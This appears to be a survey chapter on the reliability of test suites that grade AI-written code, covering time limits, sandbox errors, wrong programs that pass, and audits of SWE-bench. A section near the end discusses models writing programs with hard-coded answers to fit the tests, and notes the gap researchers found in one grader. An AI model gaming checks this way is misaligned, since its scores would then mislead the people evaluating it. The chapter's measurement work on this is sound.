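Chambon and colleagues kept 22% of the problems they started with. They dropped many of the others because they lacked Python solutions of both kinds, which the method needs even when the tests are sound. Wang and colleagues faced a similar limit and could not measure about 1,500 of the 11,690 problems in CodeContests+ because those problems had too few labelled submissions.

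Filtering tends to remove difficult problems, because they have more edge cases and new tests are more likely to expose wrong labels or wrong programs that the old tests accepted. If a filter drops every problem where this happens, most of the remaining problems will be ones whose original tests were already good enough. Chambon and colleagues set their limits partly to avoid this. On one hard problem, the new tests cut the false positive rate from 20% to 3% but rejected 19% of the solutions labelled correct. The problem stayed because the limit on such rejections was 25%, but a 15% limit would have removed it.

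Problems can also drop out because nobody managed to write usable tests for them. In a sample of 50 problems, Chambon and colleagues obtained no usable generated tests for 10. The original suites for four of those 10 accepted more than 5% of the wrong solutions, and one accepted 61%. The filters can only discard such problems, even though these problems most need new tests.

Filtering can also remove problems with several valid answers. *OJBench* leaves out problems that need a special checker, and Chambon and colleagues remove ambiguous problems instead of writing checkers for them. This excludes a sizeable category of problems, including many that ask for a construction, such as a valid order or route.

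Filtering out problems can raise a benchmark's scores just by changing the mix of problems. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and a model solves 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a score of 40%. If filtering removes 20 easy problems and 60 hard ones, and the model's solve rate in each group stays the same, its score rises to 47%. Comparing scores on the same set of problems before and after filtering the tests would show how much of a change comes from better verdicts.

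## Time limits, memory limits and the machine that runs the code

Some programs print the right answer but fail because they exceed the time limit. The result depends on the input size, the time limit and the machine as well as the program, so the same program can pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

### Why a problem has a time limit

Contest problems often have an easy solution that gives correct output but takes far too long on the largest inputs the statement allows. The time limit rules that solution out, so the limit is as much a part of the task as the required output.

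Suppose a program must decide whether the numbers in a list of length n are all different, with n up to 200,000. A naive program compares every number with every other, which takes about n² steps. A faster one sorts the list so that equal numbers end up side by side, which takes about n log₂ n steps. The table assumes a machine that does 100 million steps per second.

| Length of the list | Naive program (n²) | Sorting program (n log₂ n) |
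|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps, 0.01 seconds | 10,000 steps, 0.0001 seconds |
| 200,000 | 40 billion steps, 400 seconds | 3.5 million steps, 0.035 seconds |

With a limit of 2 seconds, both programs easily pass on a list of 1,000 numbers. The naive program first runs out of time at about 14,000 numbers, so both programs pass a suite of shorter lists, however many tests it has. Both may also pass on a long list, because if the naive program stops at the first repeated number, a repeat near the start lets it finish almost immediately.

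Input size matters more than the exact limit here. Because the naive program's running time grows with the square of the list's length, raising the limit from 2 seconds to 30 only increases the longest list it can handle from 14,000 numbers to about 55,000. It would still time out on a list of 200,000 different numbers.

Memory limits work in a similar way. A table with a row and a column for each of n numbers has n² cells. At 4 bytes per cell, it takes 4 megabytes for 1,000 numbers and 160 gigabytes for 200,000. Backspace, for example, allows 256 megabytes.

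It isn't always clear whether a program is fast enough. Li and colleagues print a Backspace program that AlphaCode wrote and present it as correct. It repeatedly removes the first letter from a Python list, and each time Python moves all the remaining letters up one place. If s and t are the same string of 100,000 letters, that is about 10 billion moves. Python moves whole blocks of memory at once, which is much faster than moving letters one by one, so the program might finish within the 2-second limit on one machine and exceed it on another.

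### Slow positives

A slow positive is a program that passes the suite with correct outputs but is too slow for the problem's real limits. Li and colleagues also looked for slow positives in their 2022 audit of 50 accepted programs per dataset. They report the share that was wrong and the share that was "wrong or slow", so the slow share is the difference between the two.

| Tests used | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Correct and fast enough |
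|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| CodeContests without generated tests or filtering | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Final CodeContests | 4% | 42% | 54% |

The published figure of 46% for the final dataset combines the 42% of programs that were slow with the 4% that were wrong. The sample had only 50 programs, 21 of them slow, so the 95% confidence interval for the slow share is about 29% to 56%.

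The share of slow programs rose from 26% to 42% as the tests improved, because the better tests removed most of the wrong programs and every other kind then made up more of what was left. Among the correct programs alone, the slow share fell from 68% (13 of 19) to 44% (21 of 48), but these samples are too small to show that the new tests caught more slow programs.

Slow programs passed because the test inputs were too small. Codeforces cuts off long tests, and mutating short ones does not make them long. Loose limits were not the cause, because Li and colleagues ran the programs under each problem's own time and memory limits. Chambon and colleagues later timed human solutions on the CodeContests tests. The average run took 0.088 seconds and 99% of runs finished within 0.463 seconds, so a program could be several times slower and still meet a 2-second limit.

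AlphaCode's solve rates on the validation problems (34.2% for its best single model) come from the same tests, so they probably include some problems for which it found only a slow solution. We can't tell how many from the audit, because it covered one program per problem from a smaller model. AlphaCode's results in simulated Codeforces contests don't have this weakness, because Codeforces ran those programs on its own full tests.

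More tests do not help if they are all small. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original CodeContests and on a version of CodeContests+ that has fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. They graded the models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. On its hard problems, the model trained on CodeContests ran out of time or memory in 28.9% of its attempts, compared with 15.8% for the one trained on CodeContests+.

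### Choosing a limit

A test suite accepts slow programs if its time limit is too loose and rejects correct ones if the limit is too tight. A limit copied from the contest site may still be wrong, because 2 seconds is a stricter limit on a machine slower than the site's.

One alternative is to time a reference solution and allow a multiple of its running time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, who are not the AlphaCode team, allow three times the reference's running time but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30:

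$$\text{limit}=\min\bigl(\max(3\,t_{\text{ref}},\;10),\;30\bigr)\ \text{seconds}$$

If a problem has no reference solution, the time limit is 10 seconds. This is meant to give correct programs enough time to finish without letting programs that may never finish run too long.

| Reference takes | Limit | Limit as a multiple of the reference's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 |
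| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 |
| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 |
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 1.5 |

The factor of three affects the limit only when the reference solution takes between 3.3 and 10 seconds. Most contest reference solutions are much faster, so the limit is usually 10 seconds, five times the limit for Backspace. If the largest test for the problem about different numbers has 20,000 numbers, the naive program needs 4 seconds, so it fails under a 2-second limit and passes under a 10-second one.

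The rule still catches programs that are far too slow, if some tests are large. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a problem where a program receives a grid of numbers and must print, for each position, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies everything into one very large number, then divides it by the number at each position. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. An all-or-nothing grader rejects it, but one that gives credit for each test passed would score it 0.84.

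Chambon and colleagues measured how much the time limit affects the share of programs accepted on LiveCodeBench. They ran each program once and applied different limits to the recorded times, so the differences don't come from rerunning the code. For a small model with ordinary training, the share accepted was as follows.

| Limit | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
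| Programs accepted | 44.2% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.2% | 30.6% |

On LiveCodeBench, about one in 20 of the programs accepted under the 10-second limit would fail under a 2-second limit, so the looser limit changes few verdicts. Some of the other accepted programs may still be too slow for a real contest. A typical LiveCodeBench test is only tens of characters long, so even an inefficient program may finish it quickly.

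The time limit can also change the gap between models' scores. A second model, which Chambon and colleagues had trained to write faster code, scored 3.6 percentage points below the first under the 10-second limit but only 1 point below under the 0.1-second limit.

Tight time limits especially affect programs written in slow languages. If an algorithm needs 50 million steps, a C++ program might take half a second and a Python program 5 seconds or more. The AlphaCode paper notes that some of the harder problems can only be solved in a fast language such as C++. This is fair in a contest, where people can choose their language. But if a benchmark requires Python and keeps the original limit, its test suite will reject every program for such a problem, even those that use the right algorithm.

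### What a timeout can hide

A grader normally stops a program when its time is up, so nobody finds out what it would have printed. Zheng and colleagues reran programs that had exceeded their time limits, giving them 100 times as much time. The programs came from models that reasoned alone, reasoned with a tool for running Python, or worked as agents in a terminal. The table covers the models they trained on tests of every size.

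| Result with 100 times the time | Reasoning alone (104 programs) | With a Python tool (89 programs) | As an agent (69 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 34.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 2.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of memory | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Still ran out of time | 49.0% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| Failed in another way | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

They also trained models on tests up to various maximum sizes. With more time, 16% to 40% of the programs passed every test across all the models, 1% to 11% gave a wrong answer, 5% to 14% ran out of memory, and 42% to 68% still did not finish.

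The share of wrong answers is low partly because Zheng and colleagues run the tests from smallest to largest and stop at the first failure. A program that times out has therefore already passed all the smaller tests. If a grader runs its largest test first, a timeout is much weaker evidence about whether the program's logic is right.

For programs that still neither passed nor gave a wrong answer, Zheng and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet several times whether the code had a bug or was just inefficient, and took the majority answer. Together with the reruns, this suggests that between 5% and 32% of the timed-out programs had a bug, depending on the model. The upper figure is less certain than the results of the reruns, because a language model can misjudge code that it only reads. Still, most of the timed-out programs seem to have had correct logic but an algorithm that was too slow.

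The memory failures stay hidden because the programs reach the time limit before the memory limit. Suppose a Python program builds a large table, adding 10 million 8-byte entries per second. It would reach a 256-megabyte limit after 3.2 seconds. A grader with a 2-second time limit would report a timeout, while one with a 10-second limit would report that the program ran out of memory.

Labeling a memory failure as a timeout doesn't change a benchmark score, since the program fails either way, but it matters when someone uses the label to decide what to change. More time won't fix a program that needs too much memory, and a model given only the word "timeout" as feedback may try to speed up the program when the real problem is the size of its tables. Researchers who count every timeout as a correct but slow program will also overestimate how often the model's logic was right.

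### Noise from the machine

Running times vary even when the program and the input stay the same. Chambon and colleagues describe a measured time as the true time with a proportional error and a delay that doesn't depend on how long the program runs:

$$t_{\text{measured}}=t_{\text{true}}\,(1+\epsilon_{\text{mult}})+\epsilon_{\text{add}}$$

They compared old and new timings from their own system and found that the fixed part of the difference was about 53 milliseconds. A delay of this size would more than double the measured time of a program that needs 50 milliseconds, but add only about 1% to one that needs 5 seconds. It would make up at least half the measured time in 76% of their LiveCodeBench runs. Short tests are therefore bad for measuring speed, even if the program is very inefficient.

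Measured speeds varied widely when programs ran on the same machines that were training the model. In one experiment, programs were ranked by speed against a fixed set of human solutions, then rerun unchanged on the same tests. Their rankings moved by an average of 41 percentage points, equivalent to a program going from faster than 70% of the human solutions to faster than 29%. An attempt to correct the timings afterwards used 36,660 pairs of measurements from the training machines and a separate cluster, but the resulting formulas predicted the cluster's timings less accurately than guessing the average would have.

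They therefore moved all the timing to the cluster, where runs don't compete with one another for the processor. The cluster's speed also drifts, but they corrected for this by estimating a fixed delay and a proportional slowdown. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. They chose a ranking method for its stability, and with it a program's score varied by about 3 percentage points between repeated measurements.

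The 41-point figure applies to speed rankings, not to the error rate of pass-or-fail verdicts. A program that needs 0.1 seconds will pass under a 10-second limit even on a very busy machine. Noise changes the verdict only when a program's running time is close to the limit, but a large suite creates many chances for this to happen. If noise pushes a correct program over the limit on 1% of its runs, and the suite has 50 tests of that size, all-or-nothing grading will reject the program about 40% of the time. In practice, a slow spell usually affects many tests at once, so the rejections would be fewer but clustered.

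This is the best argument for a generous limit, and large inputs make a generous limit safe. On the list of 200,000 numbers, the sorting program takes 0.035 seconds and the naive one takes 400 seconds. Any limit between 1 and 100 seconds would separate them, even on a machine that sometimes runs at half speed.

### Errors in the sandbox

The sandbox can also change verdicts even when programs have enough time. Fu and colleagues ran Python solutions to 8,234 CodeContests problems in Firejail, a widely used general-purpose sandbox, and in Judge, their own sandbox. The solutions passed the public tests on 6,851 problems in Firejail and on 7,058 in Judge, so at least 207 verdicts, or 2.5%, depended on the sandbox alone.

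Fu and colleagues don't break down the 207 cases, though they mention that general-purpose sandboxes have trouble with speed and compilation. With 100 tests per problem, Firejail took 28,014 seconds for the whole set and Judge took 15,514. Security rules can also cause failures. Judge stops any program that makes a system call not on its approved list, which has 78 entries for C and C++ and 312 for Python. A correct program that needs a call missing from the list will fail every time.

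Errors of this kind can be common in large training runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes training a model to work in software repositories, where it runs commands in a sandbox over many steps. Training kept crashing or improving too slowly, so the team spent a long time adjusting the learning algorithm. When they examined a sample of the model's attempts, they found that the sandbox had caused at least one failure in about 16% of them.

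One cause was full disks. Each task needs its own large software image, and at peak times the images filled about 95% of the disk space. The machines then constantly deleted old files, which slowed the sandboxes so much that 6% to 7% of all attempts timed out and became invalid. Removing images earlier reduced disk use to about 60% and these timeouts to below 1%. A separate bug overwrote system settings that the grading programs relied on, which corrupted the verdicts on another 6% to 7% of samples. Fixing it reduced that share to below 1%. Overall, the error rate in the sandbox's feedback fell from about 16% to under 2%, and training collapses became roughly ten times rarer.

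If a sandbox reverses 6% of the verdicts at random and only one program in ten is correct, more than a third of the accepted programs are wrong, even if the tests are perfect. The KwaiKAT Team don't report whether their bug affected correct and wrong programs equally.

### Practical checks

The most useful check is to rerun the reference solutions under the limits the grader will use, in the same sandbox and with the machines as busy as they will be during grading. Fu and colleagues run their reference solutions under the problem's own limits when they create the tests, but anyone who later grades programs on different machines needs to repeat this check. A reference solution that takes 1.8 seconds under a 2-second limit may pass now but fail when the machines are busier, so the limit should go up unless the solution is inefficient. It makes sense to repeat the check for each language the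 grader accepts.

Reference solutions can show that a time limit is too tight, but not that it is too loose. To detect a loose limit, the grader needs a naive program that gives correct answers but is too slow to be accepted. If that program passes, the suite either lacks large inputs or allows too much time. Such programs are easy to write for many problems, and past contest submissions that failed only because they ran out of time also work.

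Continuing to run known programs during grading helps correct for changes in the machines' speed. Chambon and colleagues mix human solutions in with the new programs for this purpose when they evaluate models. They also shuffle the tests from all the models and problems, so that a slow spell doesn't count against only one model.

The grader should also record running time, memory use and the reason for each failure separately. If a program narrowly misses the time limit, rerunning it on a lightly loaded machine takes little extra work. A correct program with a 5% chance of timing out on each run has a 0.25% chance of timing out on both, if the runs are independent. A full disk or a crashed sandbox is not evidence about the program, so the grader should repeat or exclude the run instead of recording a rejection.

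## Wrong programs that pass

A program with a mistake in its logic passes whenever no test triggers the mistake, even if every test is sound and the sandbox works. Researchers measure how often this happens by rechecking accepted programs with a stricter method, such as reading the code, running more tests or submitting the program to a contest site. They usually report a false discovery rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The measured rate tends to be too low because the stricter method can also miss mistakes.

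### Early estimates

In the AlphaCode audit, Li and colleagues read 50 accepted programs per dataset, each for a different problem. The results depend partly on how many tests each dataset had and how many programs the model generated.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Programs written per problem | Wrong, of the 50 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 30 (60%) |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 15 (30%) |
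| CodeContests before added tests and filtering | 12 | 1,000,000 | 31 (62%) |
| CodeContests as released | 204 | 1,000,000 | 2 (4%) |

With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 44% for HumanEval and 1% to 13% for the released CodeContests. A wrong program is much more likely to get through a test suite in a million attempts than in 200, so comparing the 4% with HumanEval's 30% understates how good the 4% is. However, better testing explains only part of the fall from 62% to 4%, because the filter also removed the problems with the fewest tests.

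The audit doesn't show that the model failed 60% of the APPS problems it seemed to solve, because another accepted program for the same problem may have been correct.

In 2023, EvalPlus gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass rates fell by 15% as a result. If the new tests are right, a fall like this gives an estimate of the false discovery rate. For example, if 60 of 100 programs pass the old tests and only 51 pass the new ones, then 9 of the 60, or 15%, had passed wrongly.

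### Recent checks

LiveCodeBench has many more tests than the original HumanEval, but wrong programs still pass. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming exercise site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems.

They also wrote stricter tests for 101 AtCoder problems in LiveCodeBench. The share of programs that passed every test fell by a relative 9.6%, averaged over several models. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, swapped places in the ranking, so the old tests had inflated some models' scores more than others.

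The false discovery rate also depends on how many of the model's programs are correct, so the same suite can produce rates as different as 10% and 40%. On those 101 problems, LiveCodeBench's tests accepted about 21% of the wrong human submissions. If they accept the same share of a model's wrong programs and all of its correct ones, the false discovery rate is 9.5% when two thirds of the programs are correct and 46% when a fifth are.

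*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a different task, in which a model repairs a program with deliberately inserted bugs. The researchers took 216 repaired LiveCodeBench programs that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.7%. Separately, experienced Python programmers read 100 accepted repairs and found none that were wrong, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

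Repairs probably do better because they start from an almost correct program, with fewer chances for a new mistake. According to the paper, the rejected repairs contained more unnecessary edits than the accepted ones, but four programs are too few to establish a pattern. The 1.85% figure is not a good estimate for programs that a model writes from scratch.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites Ma and colleagues for a rate of 6.5%, in a sample of 101, for wrong programs that pass the tests. The figure may be an average over problems, since Ma and colleagues compared tests on 101 problems. It can't be a share of 101 programs, because six wrong programs would be 5.9% and seven would be 6.9%.

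Xie and colleagues, who audited AtCoder's official tests, also checked 1,964 newer attempts by several models at 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. Of the attempts, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests in the problem statement. Further tests generated by five methods showed that 63 of those 596 (10.6%) were wrong, not counting programs that were only too slow. The expected outputs came from three accepted human solutions.

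That rate applies to a handful of sample tests. Fifty inputs made by the CodeContests+ method caught about 51 of the 63 wrong programs. If they rejected no correct programs, 12 of the 545 programs still accepted would be wrong, or 2.2%. Fifty inputs written by a coding agent caught about 60, which would leave 0.6% of accepted programs wrong. Both percentages are minimums, because all five methods may have missed some wrong programs.

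### One list with two names

Nunez and Najafirad print a wrong program that passed all 16 of the tests their model had written and selected. The problem gives two lists of numbers, A and B, and a series of operations. An operation can change one number in either list, ask for the smallest number in part of either list, or copy one whole list over the other. The mistake is in the code for copying:

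```python
elif x == 5:
    if y == -1:
        A = B      # a real copy would be A = B[:]
elif x == 6:
    if y == -1:
        B = A      # a real copy would be B = A[:]
```

The variable x holds the number of the operation, so the first line selects operation 5, which copies B over A. The second line checks the next number in the input, which is −1 for a copy. The third line should copy the list, but in Python `A = B` only makes the name A refer to the list that B already refers to. Writing `B[:]` would create a new list with the same contents. The last three lines have the same mistake with A and B swapped.

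Suppose A starts as 5, 7 and B as 3, 9.

| Operation | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Copy B over A | A is 3, 9 and B is 3, 9 | One list, 3, 9, under both names |
| Change the first number in A to 1 | A is 1, 9 and B is 3, 9 | One list, 1, 9, under both names |
| Print the smallest number in B | 3 | 1 |

After the first operation, the two programs return the same result for any query on either list. After the second, this is still true of A. The mistake shows only if a test copies a list, changes either the original or the copy, and then queries the other. Even then, the wrong program may pass. If the second operation had changed the 9 in A to 20, both programs would have returned 3 as the smallest number in B.

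The 16 generated tests used short series of operations and never combined the three steps. The benchmark's own tests did, and the program failed four of the eight. A test of only three operations, chosen at random from the six types, has a 4 in 216 (1.9%) chance of containing the right combination, so 16 such tests would all miss it 74% of the time. A longer series has many more chances to contain the steps in the right order.

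Removing duplicate tests would not have helped, because all 16 tests had different inputs and no two passed the same set of programs.

### Common gaps in test suites

Xie and colleagues used one agent's tests to confirm that 589 AtCoder submissions were wrong. These submissions span 74 of the 106 problems and contain 224 families of bugs. The bugs are too varied for a short list, but the gaps in testing that let them through are easier to group. For example, tests of single operations can't reveal interactions that take several steps, such as the shared list.

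Test suites also commonly miss edge cases. One of the two USA Computing Olympiad submissions in *Beyond the Verdict* got full marks even though it used a legal value as a sentinel, a marker with a special meaning. For example, a program might store −1 to mean "nothing here yet". If −1 can also be a real result, the program will treat that result as an empty slot. Ordinary inputs may never trigger this bug, so the suite needs a test designed to expose it.

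Constant answers are a more obvious weakness, as with the long random Backspace strings that almost always give NO.

Very small inputs also let wrong programs pass, because many different calculations give the same result on them. Nunez and Najafirad give the example of counting the lists of N positive whole numbers whose product is M. For N = 1 and M = 1, the answer is 1, so a program that printed N, M, or N times M would pass. Their model wrote 16 programs for the problem. Eight were wrong, and all eight passed this test. Only one of them passed a test with N = 3 and M = 12, where the answer is 18.

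Tests with small inputs also miss slow programs and arithmetic overflow. A standard 32-bit integer in C++ holds values up to about 2.1 billion, so a program that multiplies two of them works for 40,000 times 40,000 but not for 50,000 times 50,000. Ma and colleagues mention overflow among the human mistakes that model-written tests tend to miss. They found that models' mistakes resemble one another much more than people's do, so a suite that catches most of one model's errors may do poorly on code from another source.

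Tests can also miss a mistake when their writer shares the programmer's false belief. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt wrongly stated that the input list was sorted. Models of several sizes then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists. An irrelevant statement in the prompt did not have this effect. A program that finds the median by taking the list's middle element would pass tests with sorted lists but fail on most unsorted ones.

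### Trying again until something passes

If a model can keep writing programs until the suite accepts one, the extra attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass, as they do with pass@k.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. On 50 of them, half of the model's programs are correct. On the other 50, all of its programs are wrong. The test suites accept every correct program and 2% of the wrong ones, and the model stops working on a problem once the suite accepts a program. The average results are as follows.

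| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted program | Accepted program is correct | Accepted program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 53.4 | 47.6 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 66.6 | 49.0 | 17.6 |
| 200 | 99.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

The false discovery rate rises from 6% to 51% with more attempts, even though the test suites stay the same. The model soon solves the problems it can, so nearly all later attempts are on problems it can't solve, where any program that passes is wrong. After 200 attempts, the measured solve rate would be 99%, about twice the true figure.

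The number of correct programs stops rising at 49. On the solvable problems, a correct program usually passes first, but in about one case in 50 a wrong one does. The model stops once a program passes, so further attempts can't correct the error. The maximum would be lower if the suites accepted more wrong programs or the model wrote fewer correct ones.

Wrong programs may also do harm if someone uses them. If each one cancels out the benefit of one correct program, the best limit in this example is five attempts, where the number of correct programs minus the number of wrong ones is about 42. By 200 attempts, the difference is slightly negative.

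*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies this argument to unit tests. Its experiments on HumanEval and MBPP showed that false positives limit the accuracy of resampling, that the best number of attempts is often small, and that weaker models had higher false positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same link between accuracy and false positives on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, so the link isn't limited to the two older benchmarks, which have few tests.

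If the rate is a share of accepted programs, part of that link is arithmetic, since a weaker model gives the suite more wrong programs to accept. If it is a share of wrong programs, the tests must be worse at catching weaker models' mistakes. In both cases, extra attempts may not make up for a weaker model. If only 69% of its accepted programs are correct on each problem, resampling can't bring it level with a model that gets 75% right on the first attempt.

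A system can also write many candidate programs and then choose among them. CodeT, a widely used method, has the model write its own tests, groups the candidates that pass the same ones, and favours large groups that pass many tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures how well this can work with 500 candidates per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The figures are percentages of tasks.

| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
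|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT chooses a correct program | 84.1 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 26.3 |
| Best possible choice from the same test results | 88.5 | 84.2 | 61.7 | 34.0 |
| At least one candidate is correct | 93.9 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 42.9 |

A better selection rule could close only the gap between the first two rows. The gap between the last two comes from cases where a correct program and a wrong one pass and fail exactly the same generated tests, so the results can't be used to choose between them. This gap is largest, at 18.6 percentage points, on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calling software libraries. Writing more candidates might raise the bottom row, but closing the gap requires tests that give different results for the correct and wrong programs.

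Nunez and Najafirad trained their model to write more informative tests. On new problems, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 generated tests were correct according to the benchmark's tests, a false discovery rate of 13.2%. Among programs that passed only 12 to 15, 53.7% were correct. Some of the generated tests were therefore probably wrong, and requiring a perfect score would discard many correct programs.

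### Programs written to fit the tests

The shared-list program attempts the whole task but contains a mistake. Other programs fit only the tests. The clearest example is a program with hard-coded answers, which contains the expected outputs of particular tests and has no general method for computing them. Writing such a program requires some knowledge of the tests, so it is mainly a risk when a model can read them or has trained on them.

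Some researchers use "hacking" more broadly. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* applies it to models that rewrite a whole program when asked to fix one line. Such a rewrite ignores the instruction, but the resulting program may be correct.

New inputs of the same kind as the old ones help distinguish the two types of wrong program. A program with an honest mistake that passed 50 random tests probably fails on few inputs of that kind, so it should pass most new ones too. A program with stored answers will fail most of them. A program that fails on 30% of such inputs has about a 1 in 56 million chance of passing 50 independent tests. A failure rate that high on new inputs is therefore strong evidence that the program was fitted to the old tests, unless it was selected from an enormous number of attempts.

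This comparison works only if the model has not seen the new inputs. Inputs of a different kind are better for finding honest mistakes but worse for telling the two types apart, since programs of either type may fail on them. For instance, the shared-list program passed every generated test but failed half of the benchmark's tests.

Reading the code is slower but can show what a wrong program does instead of the task. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes such an inspection for a fluid simulation task. The grader checked one quantity on a standard flow, so a program could have passed by returning a stored answer. None of the three strongest models did this. Each wrote between 477 and 1,560 lines of solver code that set up its own grids.

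However, the researchers also built a minimal counterexample that passed every check without a working solver. The models had not exploited this gap, but because of it their scores were no evidence that their solvers worked.

Three programs are weak evidence of how common hard-coding is. The 100 accepted repairs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* are a somewhat better sample. Expert readers would have counted a repair with hard-coded answers as wrong, and they found none, so the true rate on that benchmark is probably below 3%. The rate could be much higher where models see the tests and have many attempts to pass them.

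A correct program can contain stored answers. If a problem allows only the whole numbers from 1 to 100 as input, a table of 100 correct answers is a complete solution. Correct programs also often treat small cases such as n = 1 separately. Treating every stored value as cheating would therefore misjudge some correct programs, so a reader or an automatic search has to check whether the code handles every legal input.

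## Tests taken from software repositories

In many newer benchmarks, the model must fix a known bug in an existing software project. The tests usually come from the project's developers, who wrote them to check one particular fix.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that later ones followed, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone reports a problem there in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, which usually includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. SWE-bench restores the code to its state before the fix and gives it to the model with the issue text. The model writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests.

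OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that grade the patch.

| Group | Before the developers' fix | After the developers' fix | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL_TO_PASS | Fail | Pass | Whether the patch solves the issue |
| PASS_TO_PASS | Pass | Pass | Whether the patch has broken anything else |

A patch must pass every test in both groups. This works well when the tests check the behavior described in the issue. In one task, the issue shows a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashing on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the new test checks that the same input gives the right expression.

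The match is much worse in a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the issue, a user points out that a setting called "copy" has no effect and asks whether they have missed something. Making the setting work would be a reasonable fix, but the developers decided to phase it out. The test therefore requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on while discussing the pull request. The model doesn't have access to that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

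### Why researchers rely on audits

A contest problem may have hundreds of labelled submissions for measuring a test suite's true positive and true negative rates, but a GitHub issue usually has only one merged fix. By construction, that fix passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them, so both rates would be 100% on these two versions, however bad the tests were.

Researchers instead have people or models examine the tasks, but it is much easier to prove that the tests accepted a wrong patch than that they rejected a correct one. One counterexample shows that an accepted patch is wrong. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a failed test doesn't show whether the patch is wrong or the test is too strict. To find out, someone has to decide what the issue asked for, and issues are often vague.

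### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove unfair tasks from the benchmark. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Altogether, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule probably removed some good tasks. The 500 tasks it selected from the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

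SWE-bench Verified still contains many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to have serious faults in the tests or the description.

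- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked functions the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the test file imports it by name. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file can't load.

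OpenAI's example of a wide test involves a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The developers fixed three issues in one pull request and tested all three, but the task description covers only one. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be faulty too, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests evidently accept at least some solutions.

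A model may still pass a faulty task by guessing the missing detail or remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter. Strict tests can therefore favour a model that saw the developers' fix in training over one that solved the problem independently. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

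### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People added a list of requirements to each issue, along with the names of any new functions the tests use. These additions should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation within months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which it published in July 2026, describes a filter that used the tasks, the models' attempts and the records of their failures to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Two groups then reviewed these separately. Agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

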